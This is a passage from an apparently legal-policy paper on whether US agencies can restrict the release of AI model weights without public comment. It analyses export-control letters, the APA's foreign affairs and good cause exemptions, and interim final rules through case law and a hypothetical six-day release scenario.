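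The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is narrow, providing only that nothing "in this section" authorizes it. This wording prevents officials from using section 3 of the order as a source of licensing power, but it does not limit the power that Commerce already had under ECRA. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the government's actions a stark contradiction of the disclaimer. That may be true as policy, but the legal contradiction is smaller because Lutnick's letter relied on ECRA.

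OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request rather than under a rule. It previewed the model's abilities to the government and, on June 26, released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

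The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

Very little law constrains a request like the one to OpenAI. An agency does not need a statute to ask for something, and because the company can legally refuse, there is usually no final decision for a court to set aside. Londoño's main complaint is that this informal system is worse than formal licensing because developers have no published standard to meet and no way to appeal.

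In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment bars officials from coercing private parties in order to punish or suppress speech. The Court let the National Rifle Association proceed with its claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because of its gun advocacy. A developer could make a similar argument about a request to withhold weights if publishing weights counts as speech, which is unsettled.

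The developer would need evidence of a threat, and Kessler supplied some. Asked how the government could make the next lab cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The government would answer that officials may warn a company about a power they lawfully hold, so the case would probably depend on whether BIS had the power to stop the release. A company that hopes for quick approval of its next model also has a reason not to sue.

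### What letters could do about open weights

In the example, federal testers find a model dangerous six days before its developer plans to post the weights. BIS could write to the developer that afternoon. It would not need to set a computing threshold or get White House review of a rule, and the developer would face criminal penalties if it posted the weights anyway. For a single known release, a letter is faster than the example rule and gives the developer fewer procedural grounds for a challenge.

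Commerce would also have a better legal argument against releasing weights, in some ways, than it had against Anthropic. There it had to treat remote use of a hosted model as an export, which is disputed, whereas someone who downloads weights receives the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. A worldwide ban is also easier to justify, because a public download is available in every country at once and the developer cannot keep foreign intelligence services out. The developer would mainly object that the EAR exclude published material, and BIS would reply that these weights are not published yet.

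A letter is close to useless once the weights are public, because BIS cannot write to thousands of downloaders it cannot identify, and the exclusion for published material would apply much more clearly. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. That is right about published weights but seems too strong for unreleased ones, which sit on servers controlled by one company or a few.

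BIS also cannot write to a small lab it has not heard of, and US export law mostly does not apply to a Chinese developer releasing its own model from China. The voluntary framework does little to cover these cases, since US companies' open-weight models are reportedly exempt from it.

The compromise that ended the Anthropic dispute would be hard to repeat for open weights. Lutnick could restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations, and keep the right to change the list, because Anthropic still controlled access. A developer could share unreleased weights with selected partners under contract, but that is not an open release, and any partner could leak them. BIS cannot reverse an open release once it allows one, so it would have a strong reason to keep the order in force. A letter that applies "until further notice" also does not lapse after 180 days, as the example rule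 does.

BIS would also have to decide whether to warn the developer first. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model before they imposed the control. A warning is fairer and might make the order unnecessary, but an open-weight developer, once warned, could upload the model before the letter arrived.

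## The foreign affairs exemption from public comment

A letter binds only the company that receives it, so an agency that wants to stop every developer at once needs a rule. BIS can issue one without public comment because ECRA has its own exemption. An agency acting under another statute has to find an exception in the APA. The foreign affairs exemption is the most attractive one, because the agency does not have to prove an emergency to use it.

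### What the exemption removes

Under 5 U.S.C. 553(a)(1), the section's rulemaking requirements do not apply to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". An agency whose rule qualifies can skip publishing a proposal, taking comments, responding to them and waiting 30 days before the rule takes effect. Unlike an agency relying on good cause, it also doesn't have to explain in the rule why it skipped these steps.

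Rules that qualify for the foreign affairs exemption must still meet other requirements, including the Congressional Review Act's 60-day wait for major rules. The 1993 executive order on White House review exempts most foreign affairs rules, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods and services, so OIRA would probably still review a rule about sending weights abroad.

Most importantly for a developer, it can still bring an ordinary APA suit, which it cannot do under ECRA. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Federal judge vacates Trump policy that suspended processing of immigration visas* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in New York vacated a policy of Secretary of State Marco Rubio that had suspended visa applications from 75 countries. The judge found the policy "contrary to law and in excess of statutory authority". The court reviewed the policy even though few subjects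 are closer to foreign affairs than visas.

Donohue (2026), in *The National Security Administrative State*, describes the APA as an attempt to guard against authoritarianism while leaving the country flexible enough to defend itself. The exceptions for military and foreign affairs were part of that flexibility. But the House committee that reported the bill in 1946 did not want agencies to read them loosely. It warned in its report that an agency's work does not become a foreign affairs function merely because some of it happens abroad. The committee had in mind matters so sensitive that public rulemaking "would provoke definitely undesirable international consequences".

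Courts still disagree about whether that phrase is the legal test. Migala (2024), in a history of the exemption, describes the case law as sparse and increasingly divided and worries that even traditional uses of the exemption are now at risk.

### The test of undesirable consequences

*Yassini v. Crosland* (1980) arose from the Iran hostage crisis. After the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, the immigration service withdrew the permission it had given some Iranians to stay in the United States temporarily. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, excused the lack of public comment because it was satisfied that the head of the service was carrying out a presidential directive and had consulted the Attorney General, who had consulted the President. The court also warned that the exemption would become far too broad if it covered immigration decisions generally.

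The government won again in *Rajah v. Mukasey*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 2008. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Attorney General required men and boys over 16 from 25 countries to register and give fingerprints. He took comments on the general regulation that created the registration system, but not on the later notices that named the countries.

Four men whom the government had ordered deported after they registered argued that the notices were invalid. The court disagreed, and identified three harms that comments would have caused:

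- The government might have had to reveal intelligence to explain why it saw some of a country's citizens as a threat.
- A public debate about those citizens could have damaged relations with their governments.
- The delay would have made it harder to collect intelligence and prepare for an attack.

The court did not require the government to have stated these harms in the notices, since it thought them evident.

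In *East Bay Sanctuary Covenant v. Trump* (2018), the government invoked the exemption for a rule denying asylum to people who crossed the southern border outside an official entry point. It argued that the rule would help its negotiations with Mexico. The Ninth Circuit accepted that negotiations were under way, but could not see from the record why they required the rule to take effect immediately. The court said the exemption applies when the international consequences of taking public comment first are obvious, or when the government has explained why the rule cannot wait.

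The "consequences" in this test are those of taking public comments. A rule that addresses a serious foreign threat can still fail the test if two months of public discussion would do no international harm.

### The "clearly and directly" test

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied a stricter test in *I.A. v. Barr* and its companion case, *Capital Area Immigrants' Rights Coalition v. Trump* (2020). Both cases challenged a regulation that denied asylum to people who reached the southern border without first seeking protection in a country they had passed through. The regulation took effect on the day it was published, and the government invited comments afterwards.

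Judge Timothy Kelly began with the statute's text. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court above him, had held in 1978 that the exceptions in this part of section 553 apply only when the excepted subject is "clearly and directly" involved. Kelly then used a 1945 dictionary to interpret "function" as an activity characteristic of foreign affairs. A rule therefore qualifies only if it clearly and directly involves the activities by which governments conduct relations with each other, and it is not enough that the rule affects other countries or negotiations with them.

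He gave two examples of rules that do qualify. In 1994, the D.C. Circuit applied the exemption to a rule recognizing Mexican commercial driving licences. The rule only carried out an agreement with Mexico, so comments would have been pointless because the United States had already committed itself. In 2010, the Second Circuit applied the exemption to a State Department decision freeing the housing of foreign diplomatic staff from local property tax.

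Kelly rejected the consequences test because it comes from a committee report rather than the statute, and because it duplicates the good cause exemption. He added that the asylum rule would have failed the test anyway, because no official had explained in a sworn statement how comments would damage the negotiations, and the government's own invitation to comment made that claim hard to believe. He also refused to defer to the agencies on the scope of the exemption, though he was willing to defer to predictions about foreign relations that were supported by evidence.

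Two years later, the State Department itself lost under the same test in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. It had required people to have a passport before applying to the annual visa lottery, and the plaintiffs could not afford one just to enter.

Kelly's reasoning is closer to the text, but as a trial court's reading, it does not bind other judges. The D.C. Circuit has not adopted the consequences test or ruled on his full definition. A developer can usually sue either in Washington or at home, so one based in San Francisco would have good reason to file in Washington.

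### The trade cases

Courts have been more generous to the government in trade cases. In *Mast Industries v. Regan* (1984), an importer challenged new customs rules for deciding a garment's country of origin. The rules were meant to stop exporters from avoiding textile quotas by routing goods through other countries. The Court of International Trade said the meaning of a foreign affairs function was "hardly clear" but upheld the rules. In *American Association of Exporters and Importers v. United States* (1985), the Federal Circuit upheld new criteria for deciding when rising textile imports justified asking an exporting country for talks. It described the criteria as closely linked to the government's political agenda with other countries.

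The *Mast* court and Kelly both rejected the consequences test because the good cause exception already covers the cases that would meet it. But the court used this argument to excuse the government from showing any harm, while Kelly used it to require a more direct link to diplomacy. They are right about the overlap, but it doesn't settle how wide the foreign affairs exemption should be.

The textile cases are the best precedents for an agency restricting model weights, since they concern business regulation and the movement of goods. In those cases, the agencies were exercising power that Congress had given the President to negotiate textile limits with foreign governments. A weights rule might lack that connection, because a rule barring an American company from publishing its own software is not part of an agreement with another government. The 1985 court also found that public comment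 would have had undesirable international consequences, which Kelly summarized as trade dumping.

### Rubio's determination

In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio tried to settle the question with a notice in the Federal Register (2025). He determined that all federal agency efforts to control the movement of people or "the transfer of goods, services, data, technology, and other items" across US borders are a foreign affairs function under the APA. Model weights are plainly data or technology, so the notice would cover any rule against sending them abroad.

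Jacobs (2025), in *Rubio Declares Most Immigration Actions Exempt from Federal Notice-and-Comment Requirements*, expected the exemption to apply to most changes in immigration rules as a result. Trade lawyers were more doubtful, and several said in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* that courts would decide the exemption's scope for themselves. A former official pointed out that the notice would change little for ordinary export controls, because ECRA already exempts them. The notice could matter more for another BIS office, which uses its IEEPA authority to restrict Chinese technology in products such as connected cars.

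*The Trump Admin's Attempt to Redefine a 'Foreign Affairs Function'* (Claussen and Meyer, 2025) argues that the notice does little on its own. Nearly every agency regulates something with an international element, and Congress did not mean to exempt all of that work from public comment. The paper also argues that the timing was poor, because the notice came soon after *Loper Bright* required judges to interpret statutes for themselves. This seems right, and the government's position was weak even before *Loper Bright*, because the APA applies to all agencies and courts did not defer to any one agency's reading of it.

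The main rulings of 2026 on the exemption have gone against the government. In February, the Justice Department issued a rule under which its immigration appeals board would dismiss most appeals without considering them. The department claimed the exemption, arguing that faster removals would "build on momentum with international partners". In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set aside the central parts of the rule the day before it was due to take effect. He found that the rule failed both tests because it applied US law to people in the United States, and because the department's reasoning would have exempted almost any immigration rule from public comment, as well as rules on subjects from aviation to the environment. ILRC's *New BIA Procedural Rules*, an advisory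 for immigration lawyers, lists several provisions as still blocked.

In June, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck down a $100,000 fee on petitions for H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. Among other faults, the agencies had skipped public comment without offering evidence that taking comments would have caused international harm. The government appealed within days, according to The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Appeals Ruling Striking Down $100,000 H-1B Fee Requirement* (2026). Thompson Hine's *Federal Court Strikes Down $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reports that Sorokin temporarily put the fee back in force by suspending his order while the government asked the appeals court for a longer stay. A judge in Washington had upheld the same fee in 2025, finding that the President had the power to impose it and that the agencies could carry out his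 instruction.

Neither Moss nor Sorokin mentioned Rubio's determination when discussing the exemption. An agency could still cite it as evidence that the State Department considers a subject sensitive, but a sentence covering every transfer of every item across the border is weak evidence about one AI model.

### The proposal to abolish the exemption

In 1973, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended that Congress eliminate the exemption. It relied on a study by Arthur Bonfield, a law professor at the University of Iowa, who argued that a blanket exemption was unnecessary. In his view, many military and foreign affairs rules affect the public in ordinary ways, and their subject alone does not justify excluding the public. He argued that a narrower exception would protect classified material and that the good cause exemption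 already covers urgent cases.

Congress never acted on the recommendation, so the exemption remains law. The government can fairly argue that judges should not read the exemption so narrowly that it has no effect when Congress chose to keep it. Still, Bonfield's argument applies well to model weights. The case for a fast rule depends on secret test results and a release date six days away, and an agency can address both without classifying the rule as foreign affairs.

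### Applying the tests to model weights

The exemption would matter if Commerce relied on IEEPA instead of ECRA to restrict foreign access, for instance by forbidding developers from making covered weights available to people in a few rival countries.

That rule would have a reasonable chance of passing the consequences test. During a comment period, a developer could post the weights and foreign intelligence services could download them. Explaining the danger might also reveal what the United States knows about those services' plans. Both harms resemble harms the court accepted in *Rajah*.

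The "clearly and directly" test would be harder to pass, because the rule regulates American companies and does not carry out an international agreement. The government could reply that denying technology to a rival's military is a traditional tool of foreign policy, and that IEEPA gives the power to the President, as the textile statute did. Its position would be much stronger if the United States had already agreed with its allies to restrict the same weights and the rule only implemented that agreement.

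The domestic version of the example rule would probably fail both tests, because it stops Americans from publishing to other Americans and rests on a statute with no connection to diplomacy. If officials are worried about attacks on US hospitals, the harm from waiting for comments is serious but not international, so it supports a claim of good cause rather than the foreign affairs exemption.

The government's best argument is that no online release is purely domestic, since anyone in Beijing or Moscow can download the weights. But this is equally true of a scientific paper, a recipe or a software update, so accepting the argument would let an agency regulate almost anything online without public comment. Moss and Kelly both rejected arguments because they had no limit.

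The government could limit the argument to models that would give a foreign military a significant new capability. This narrower argument is more persuasive, and it would exclude recipes. But the example rule covers every model above 10^26 operations, whether or not a foreign military would want it, so the agency would have to rewrite the threshold before relying on this argument.

### What the agency would need in its record

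The government lost several of these cases because it asserted international harm without evidence. An agency with six days could do better if it prepared the following before publication:

- A sworn statement from a senior State Department or intelligence official, naming the foreign governments or groups likely to use the weights and explaining what would happen if the agency waited for comments.
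- Test results showing what the model can do, and a comparison with weights that are already public.
- Records showing that the agency consulted the State Department, and copies of any agreement with another government that the rule carries out.
- A classified supplement for the judge, if the public explanation would reveal intelligence.

The agency should also state its reasons in the rule. *Rajah* excused the government from doing so, but Moss noted that courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time. Inviting comments after the rule takes effect is sensible. It weakens any claim that public debate is itself harmful, but not a claim that delay would be harmful.

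The two-stage design in *Rajah* is safer for an agency that starts early. The Attorney General published the general regulation as a proposal in June 2002 and made it final in August. An agency could likewise take comments now on a rule that lets it freeze the release of any model that performs a specified kind of attack in federal tests, then apply the rule to particular models as results come in. The agency would still need a statute that allows the freeze. But freezing one developer's model would probably count as an order, which needs no public comment, so the agency might never have to rely on the foreign affairs exemption.

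## The good cause exemption and the claim of urgency

The domestic version of the example rule probably falls outside the foreign affairs exemption, so the agency would need good cause to skip public comment. Agencies routinely claim good cause. They issued about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, and cited good cause for roughly three-quarters of those, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Many courts, however, say the exemption should be "narrowly construed and only reluctantly countenanced", and they sometimes find that an agency's emergency was not urgent enough or that the agency had no evidence for it.

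### What the agency has to find

Under section 553(b)(B) of the U.S. Code, an agency can skip the proposal and the comments if it finds, for good cause, that they would be any one of the following:

- "Impracticable": the agency could not do its job in time if it had to take comments.
- "Unnecessary": the rule is so minor or technical that the public has little interest in it.
- "Contrary to the public interest": the comment process would itself do harm, for example by setting off the conduct the agency wants to prevent.

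A ban on publishing AI models is neither minor nor technical, so the agency would rely on the other two grounds. They overlap, and courts rarely separate them. Congress considered limiting the exemption to an "unavoidable lack of time or other emergency" when it wrote the APA, but chose broader wording.

The agency must put the good cause finding and a brief statement of its reasons in the rule itself. It cannot use the exemption where another statute requires notice or a hearing, so an agency relying on a general statute for the domestic version of the rule should first check that statute for such a requirement.

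To drop the 30-day wait, an agency must make a separate finding of good cause under section 553(d)(3) and publish it with the rule. This provision doesn't list the three grounds for skipping public comment, and some courts treat it as easier to satisfy than the comment exemption. They weigh the need for immediate action against fairness to people who need time to prepare. In a 1992 case about limits on orange sales, the Ninth Circuit accepted an agency's reasons for dropping the wait but not for dropping comments. Many other courts apply the same reasoning to both exemptions.

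If an agency's only error is its finding of good cause to skip the 30-day waiting period, it may not lose the whole rule. Two appeals courts have held that such a rule should simply take effect 30 days late. That delay would still make the example rule useless against a release planned for next week.

### How strictly courts check the finding

Appeals courts have disagreed about how much to defer to an agency's claim of good cause. The Sixth Circuit has decided for itself whether good cause existed, while the Fifth Circuit has asked only whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained.

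In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Brown (2014) explained that the D.C. Circuit decides for itself whether the facts amount to good cause, because no agency has special authority to interpret the APA. The court defers to the agency's factual findings unless they are arbitrary. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Loper Bright* probably settles the disagreement over how courts should review good cause claims in favour of something close to this approach.

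The choice of standard may matter less than it seems. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits applied different standards to the same Justice Department rule on sex offender registration, and both rejected the department's claim of good cause.

Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, a court would probably accept a federal tester's finding that a model can break into well-defended networks. The court would then decide for itself whether that danger made taking public comments impracticable. This suits the government fairly well, because test results are its best evidence.

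### Emergencies that courts accepted

The closest precedent for a security emergency is *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Rogers, 2004). In August 2002, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), created after the September 11 attacks, told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that two Saudi pilots with US licences were security risks. The FAA moved to revoke their licences, and the pilots appealed. In January 2003, the agencies dropped those cases and issued new rules without taking comments. Under these rules, the FAA automatically suspends the licence of any pilot the TSA identifies as a threat.

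The pilots argued that the rules were not urgent because the FAA could already revoke a licence immediately. The D.C. Circuit replied that the FAA's existing power was optional, while the new rules made suspension automatic. The court accepted the agencies' short, general finding that the rules were needed to prevent "a possible imminent hazard to aircraft, persons, and property", largely because the threat of another attack using aircraft was real.

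*Jifry* would help an agency answer a developer who argues that the government could have used an existing power instead. But the rules in that case came 16 months after terrorists had used aircraft to kill thousands of people. An agency worried about a model that has not yet harmed anyone would need more evidence.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services required staff at many health facilities to be vaccinated against COVID-19 without taking comments first, because he expected a surge in cases. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court held that he had good cause. The decision helps an agency that wants to act before a dangerous release, because the surge had not yet arrived. Trial courts rejected good cause claims for some other pandemic rules, so an agency that cites a well-known emergency must still connect it to the rule.

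### Emergencies that courts doubted

A company's financial trouble is usually not good cause for skipping public comment. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Brown (2012) described how most makers of heavy diesel engines had spent hundreds of millions of dollars to meet a pollution limit, while Navistar had chosen a technology that failed to meet it. Navistar was running out of the credits that let it keep selling its engines, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an interim rule without taking public comments. The rule let manufacturers sell non-compliant engines for a penalty of $1,919 each. Navistar's competitors sued, and the D.C. Circuit cancelled the rule.

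The court found a threat only to Navistar's "bottom line", not to the environment, safety or national security. It also rejected two arguments that an agency might make for the example rule. EPA argued that its rule was temporary, but the court replied that accepting this argument would let agencies issue short-lived rules for any plausible reason. EPA also argued that skipping comments would not harm the public. The court replied that the agency must instead show that *taking* comments would be harmful.

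The 180-day limit could still help justify the example rule when combined with other factors. In 1987, the same court accepted an interim rule partly because it was temporary and the agency had already compiled a record on the subject.

In *Sorenson*, the danger was more plausible, but the agency had not documented it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) pays companies to provide captioned phone calls for people with hearing loss. Costs were rising fast, and the FCC restricted the service without taking comments because "there could be insufficient funds available". Brown wrote that this was perhaps a cause for concern, "but hardly a crisis". The record did not show when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or whether the FCC had reasonable alternatives. An agency restricting model weights should expect the same questions about when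 the weights would be released.

In November 2025, the D.C. Circuit doubted an agency's safety claim in *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, had issued an interim rule that stopped states from giving commercial licences to most drivers whose legal home is abroad. The agency cited at least five fatal crashes that year. But the court calculated from the agency's data that these drivers held about 5% of the licences and were involved in about 0.2% of fatal crashes. The agency also expected less experienced drivers to replace them. The court suspended the rule by two votes to one, finding it unlikely that the agency had shown good cause or any net safety benefit.

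The reasoning about replacement drivers applies well to model weights, because a court would doubt that a ban was urgent if users could download an equally capable Chinese model.

The FMCSA later won a partial victory by following the ordinary rulemaking process. It consulted the states, considered more than 8,000 comments and reissued the rule with minor changes in *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026). In May 2026, a different panel of the court refused to suspend the reissued rule, again by two votes to one (*Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2026)). For the new version, the agency relied on the states' inability to check foreign driving records and used the crashes only as illustrations.

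*Trump administration's crackdown on immigrant truckers rolls into appeals court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit scheduled argument in the dispute for September 15. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions* reports that judges questioned the safety rationale. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December. The challenge to the interim rule has been on hold since February, according to a court filing by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026). The 2025 ruling on good cause therefore remains only a prediction of who would win, and the court may never finally decide the point.

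### When advance notice would defeat the rule

Publishing a proposed rule gives the people it would affect a chance to act before it takes effect. In cases about federal price controls in the 1970s, a special appeals court accepted this as a reason to skip public comment. The court thought it reasonable to predict that sellers could rush to raise their prices before a freeze announced in advance, and that producers could hold back oil until an announced price increase, making the shortage worse.

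Other agencies have had less success with the argument. In *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Co. v. FERC* (1992), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission said that advance notice of stricter permit rules would make developers hurry to build environmentally damaging projects. But companies plan construction projects long in advance, whereas a seller can change a price quickly. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument because the commission had offered no evidence that developers could or would speed up, and the court refused to rely on the commission's expertise alone.

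The Ninth Circuit also demanded evidence when it twice rejected the government's claim that advance notice of new asylum restrictions would cause a surge in border crossings. It reasoned that announcing a rule will often, or perhaps always, cause a temporary rise in the conduct the rule restricts, so accepting such a rise as good cause would let agencies avoid taking comments almost every time. Judge Timothy Kelly in Washington, whose ruling on the foreign affairs exemption also concerned an asylum rule, reached the same conclusion.

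The most detailed recent evidence of a surge appears in Judge Karen Henderson's dissent from the 2025 trucking decision. The FMCSA had argued that drivers who were about to lose eligibility would rush to get licences during a comment period. It noted that after it announced in June 2021 that new training requirements would apply from February 2022, the number of licences states issued nearly doubled in the month before the deadline. Henderson thought this evidence was more than enough. The majority did not discuss the surge, so the decision gives little guidance on how much evidence would be enough in a stronger case.

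Publishing weights is much more like raising a price than building a pipeline, because a developer with a finished model can upload it within hours of reading the Federal Register. The harm is also harder to undo than in the earlier cases, where officials could order a seller to lower a price or a state could cancel a driver's licence.

This gives the government a decent answer to the Ninth Circuit's worry that the argument has no limit. An agency could claim good cause only where people can act within days, the harm would be serious, and no later rule could repair it. Very few rules meet all three conditions.

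The agency would still need evidence that developers would rush to release model weights before the rule took effect. No federal agency has yet proposed a general ban on open-weight releases, so officials have no earlier rush to cite. They could look for a similar case, such as a rise in chip shipments before earlier export rules took effect. They could also list the developers that hold finished models above the threshold and have publicly said they plan to release them.

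A developer could reply that companies have reasons not to publish early, since doing so might mean releasing an unfinished model, skipping their own safety tests and damaging their relationship with the government. A proposed ban would also give labs that keep their weights private little reason to start publishing them, so the realistic risk comes from the few developers that already intend to publish.

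However, the agency doesn't need to show a large surge. The asylum and trucking claims depended on numbers because each additional person added only a little to the supposed harm. With weights, one upload of a dangerous model is enough to cause the harm. The developer in the example has announced a release in six days, before even a short comment period would end, so the agency doesn't need to predict a rush. It only needs to show that the model is dangerous and that the release date is real.

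The example rule is vulnerable because it binds every developer with a model above 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that the agency should have stopped the one dangerous release with an order and taken comments before restricting other models. The government would reply, plausibly, that an order against one company would alert the others, but it would need the same evidence of a rush to release. A rule covering every large model on the basis of one test result probably would not survive, though one limited to models that had demonstrated the dangerous ability in federal tests would have a good chance.

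Other ways to shorten the process don't solve the problem. The APA lets an agency skip the published notice if it names everyone subject to the rule and serves them personally, or if they otherwise have actual notice. Few developers train models this large, so serving them all might be feasible. But in *Mack Trucks*, the court said that actual notice must be as informative as a published proposal, and private notice would warn the companies that could publish their weights. The agency also couldn't realistically propose a ban now and later punish releases made before the ban was final, since a rule has only future effect.

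### Emergencies caused by the agency's own delay

Courts generally expect an agency that claims an emergency to act quickly and do not let it rely on an emergency that its own delay created or made worse. In 1989, the Ninth Circuit rejected the FAA's claim of urgency for restrictions on parachuting because the agency had waited two years to issue them. In 2020, a federal trial court in California collected cases in which delays of six to eight months had undermined a claim of good cause. But two months of preparation did not count against the government in *Biden v. Missouri*.

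*Jifry* is harder to fit into this pattern. Five months passed between the TSA's letters about the pilots and the new rules. An agency could cite the case as a sign that courts tolerate more delay when security is at stake, but it is weak support because the court did not discuss the delay.

A delay can hurt the agency because it may have used up time in which the agency could have taken comments. It may also suggest that officials did not believe there was an emergency.

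Suppose the government had access to the model in the example 30 days before its release. If testing took 24 days and officials issued the rule immediately afterwards, the agency would have a good explanation for acting six days before the release. If testers reported the danger on day three and officials spent three weeks discussing it, a developer would say the government created its own deadline.

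Even then, the agency would have a partial answer, because an ordinary rule usually takes at least 60 days and it could not have finished one before the release. The three lost weeks would matter mainly as evidence that nobody had treated the danger as urgent. They could also matter because the agency might have used them to take comments for two weeks or to negotiate with the developer.

A determined developer would argue that the government's delay began much earlier. BIS asked the public about controls on AI in 2018 and later created an export control entry for some closed weights, so the government has known for years that it might want to restrict weights and could have written an ordinary rule. If the voluntary framework does exempt US companies' open-weight models, officials may also have learned of the danger late because they chose not to examine those models earlier.

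*Biden v. Missouri* suggests that this argument goes too far. The pandemic was more than a year and a half old when the Secretary acted, but the surge he expected was new. Similarly, officials can know for years that open weights might become dangerous without knowing that a particular model is. A court should measure the delay from when the government had evidence of the specific danger, or would have had it without ignoring obvious warnings.

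The agency will find it harder to explain why it did not take comments on a general rule before any dangerous model existed. It cannot easily argue that advance notice would have caused a rush to publish, because publishing harmless models does little damage. That argument is therefore weakest for the period when the agency had the most time to take comments. Keeping a secret draft of an emergency rule ready for use further weakens the agency's case, since the draft shows that officials foresaw the problem.

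The best protection is the two-stage design from *Rajah*, in which the agency takes early comments on a general procedure. If it has not done that, the agency should keep a dated record of when it received the model, when each test finished and who decided what.

### A finding for the example rule

A finding for the domestic version might read as follows, with the blanks filled from the agency's records.

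| Sentence in the finding | What a court would test |
|---|---|
| 1. "The agency finds that notice and public comment before this rule takes effect are impracticable and contrary to the public interest." | The legal conclusion. The court decides it for itself, using the facts below. |
| 2. "On [date], federal testers found that [model] broke into [number] of [number] well-defended test networks with little human help." | **Tested.** The court would look for the results and methods, but would probably defer to reasonable expert judgments. |
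| 3. "No model with publicly available weights performed comparably in the same tests." | **Tested.** If this is wrong, the ban may have no net benefit. |
| 4. "The developer has announced that it will publish the weights on [date], six days from now." | Easy to check, and hard to dispute if the announcement is public. |
| 5. "Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them." | Unlikely to be disputed. |
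| 6. "At least [number] other developers hold finished models above the threshold and would probably publish them during a comment period, because [evidence]." | **Tested hardest.** A bare prediction would probably fail. |
| 7. "An order against one developer would not prevent these releases, because [reasons]." | **Tested.** The court would ask about reasonable alternatives. |
| 8. "The agency received the test results on [date] and issued this rule [number] days later." | **Tested** against the agency's emails and records for signs of delay. |
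| 9. "The rule lapses after 180 days, and the agency invites comments now." | Helpful alongside the other reasons, but not enough alone. |
| 10. "A 30-day wait would allow the release described above, so the agency also finds good cause to make this rule effective on publication." | **Tested** separately, sometimes under an easier standard. |

The example rule is most vulnerable in sentence 6, because the test results in sentence 2 cover only one model. Limiting the ban to models that perform a specified kind of attack would avoid much of the problem, but officials would then have to test each model or rely on the developer's own results.

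The agency also needs to get these reasons right before it publishes the rule. In the 2025 trucking case, the FMCSA's lawyers offered a new explanation for why the agency had not consulted the states, and the D.C. Circuit refused to consider it because the agency had given a different explanation in the rule.

The need for secrecy makes the rule harder to draft, because a detailed account of the tests could help attackers. In *Jifry*, the judges read classified intelligence reports when deciding whether the two pilots were security risks. An agency could similarly give the court the test details in private, but it would still have to explain in the rule itself why it could not wait.

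## Interim final rules, and how Commerce has used them for AI

An agency that skips public comment beforehand often asks for it afterwards by issuing an interim final rule. The rule takes effect immediately or after a short delay, and the agency invites comments in the same document, with a later deadline. The agency can then issue a final rule that confirms, changes or withdraws the interim one. If it does nothing, the interim rule stays in force unless it has an end date. The APA does not mention interim final rules.

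An interim final rule is lawful only if the agency had a valid reason for skipping the proposal. Under a statute subject to the APA, the agency needs good cause or another exception, and inviting comments afterwards is not a substitute. In *Mack Trucks*, the court vacated EPA's engine rule even though it was an interim rule. Under an exempt statute such as ECRA, the agency usually does not have to take comments. BIS often invites them anyway, but a developer cannot sue under the APA if BIS ignores them.

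### Whether later comments repair the missing ones

In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court partly accepted that an agency can make up for a missing proposal by taking comments later. In October 2017, three federal departments had issued two interim final rules letting more employers refuse, on religious or moral grounds, to cover contraception in their health plans. The departments took comments and issued final rules a year later with few changes. Pennsylvania and New Jersey argued that the final rules were invalid because the departments had never published a notice of proposed rulemaking and had not kept an open mind about the comments.

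The Court rejected both arguments. The interim rules had stated the departments' legal authority and the terms of the new policy, as Section 553 requires of a notice, and the document's label did not matter. The appeals court's open-mindedness test has no basis in the APA's text. The departments had also explained the final rules and published them at least 30 days before they took effect.

The decision protects the final rule, but the Court did not decide whether the departments had good cause for the interim ones. The decision is therefore less useful for the domestic version of the example rule, which is meant to operate before any final rule exists. A developer could challenge the agency's claim of good cause throughout the 180 days.

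*Little Sisters* would help an agency that wants to follow with a permanent ban, but the schedule would be tight. A 60-day comment period and the 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect would use up 120 of the 180 days, leaving the agency 60 days to read and answer the comments and get White House clearance.

### How often agencies answer the comments

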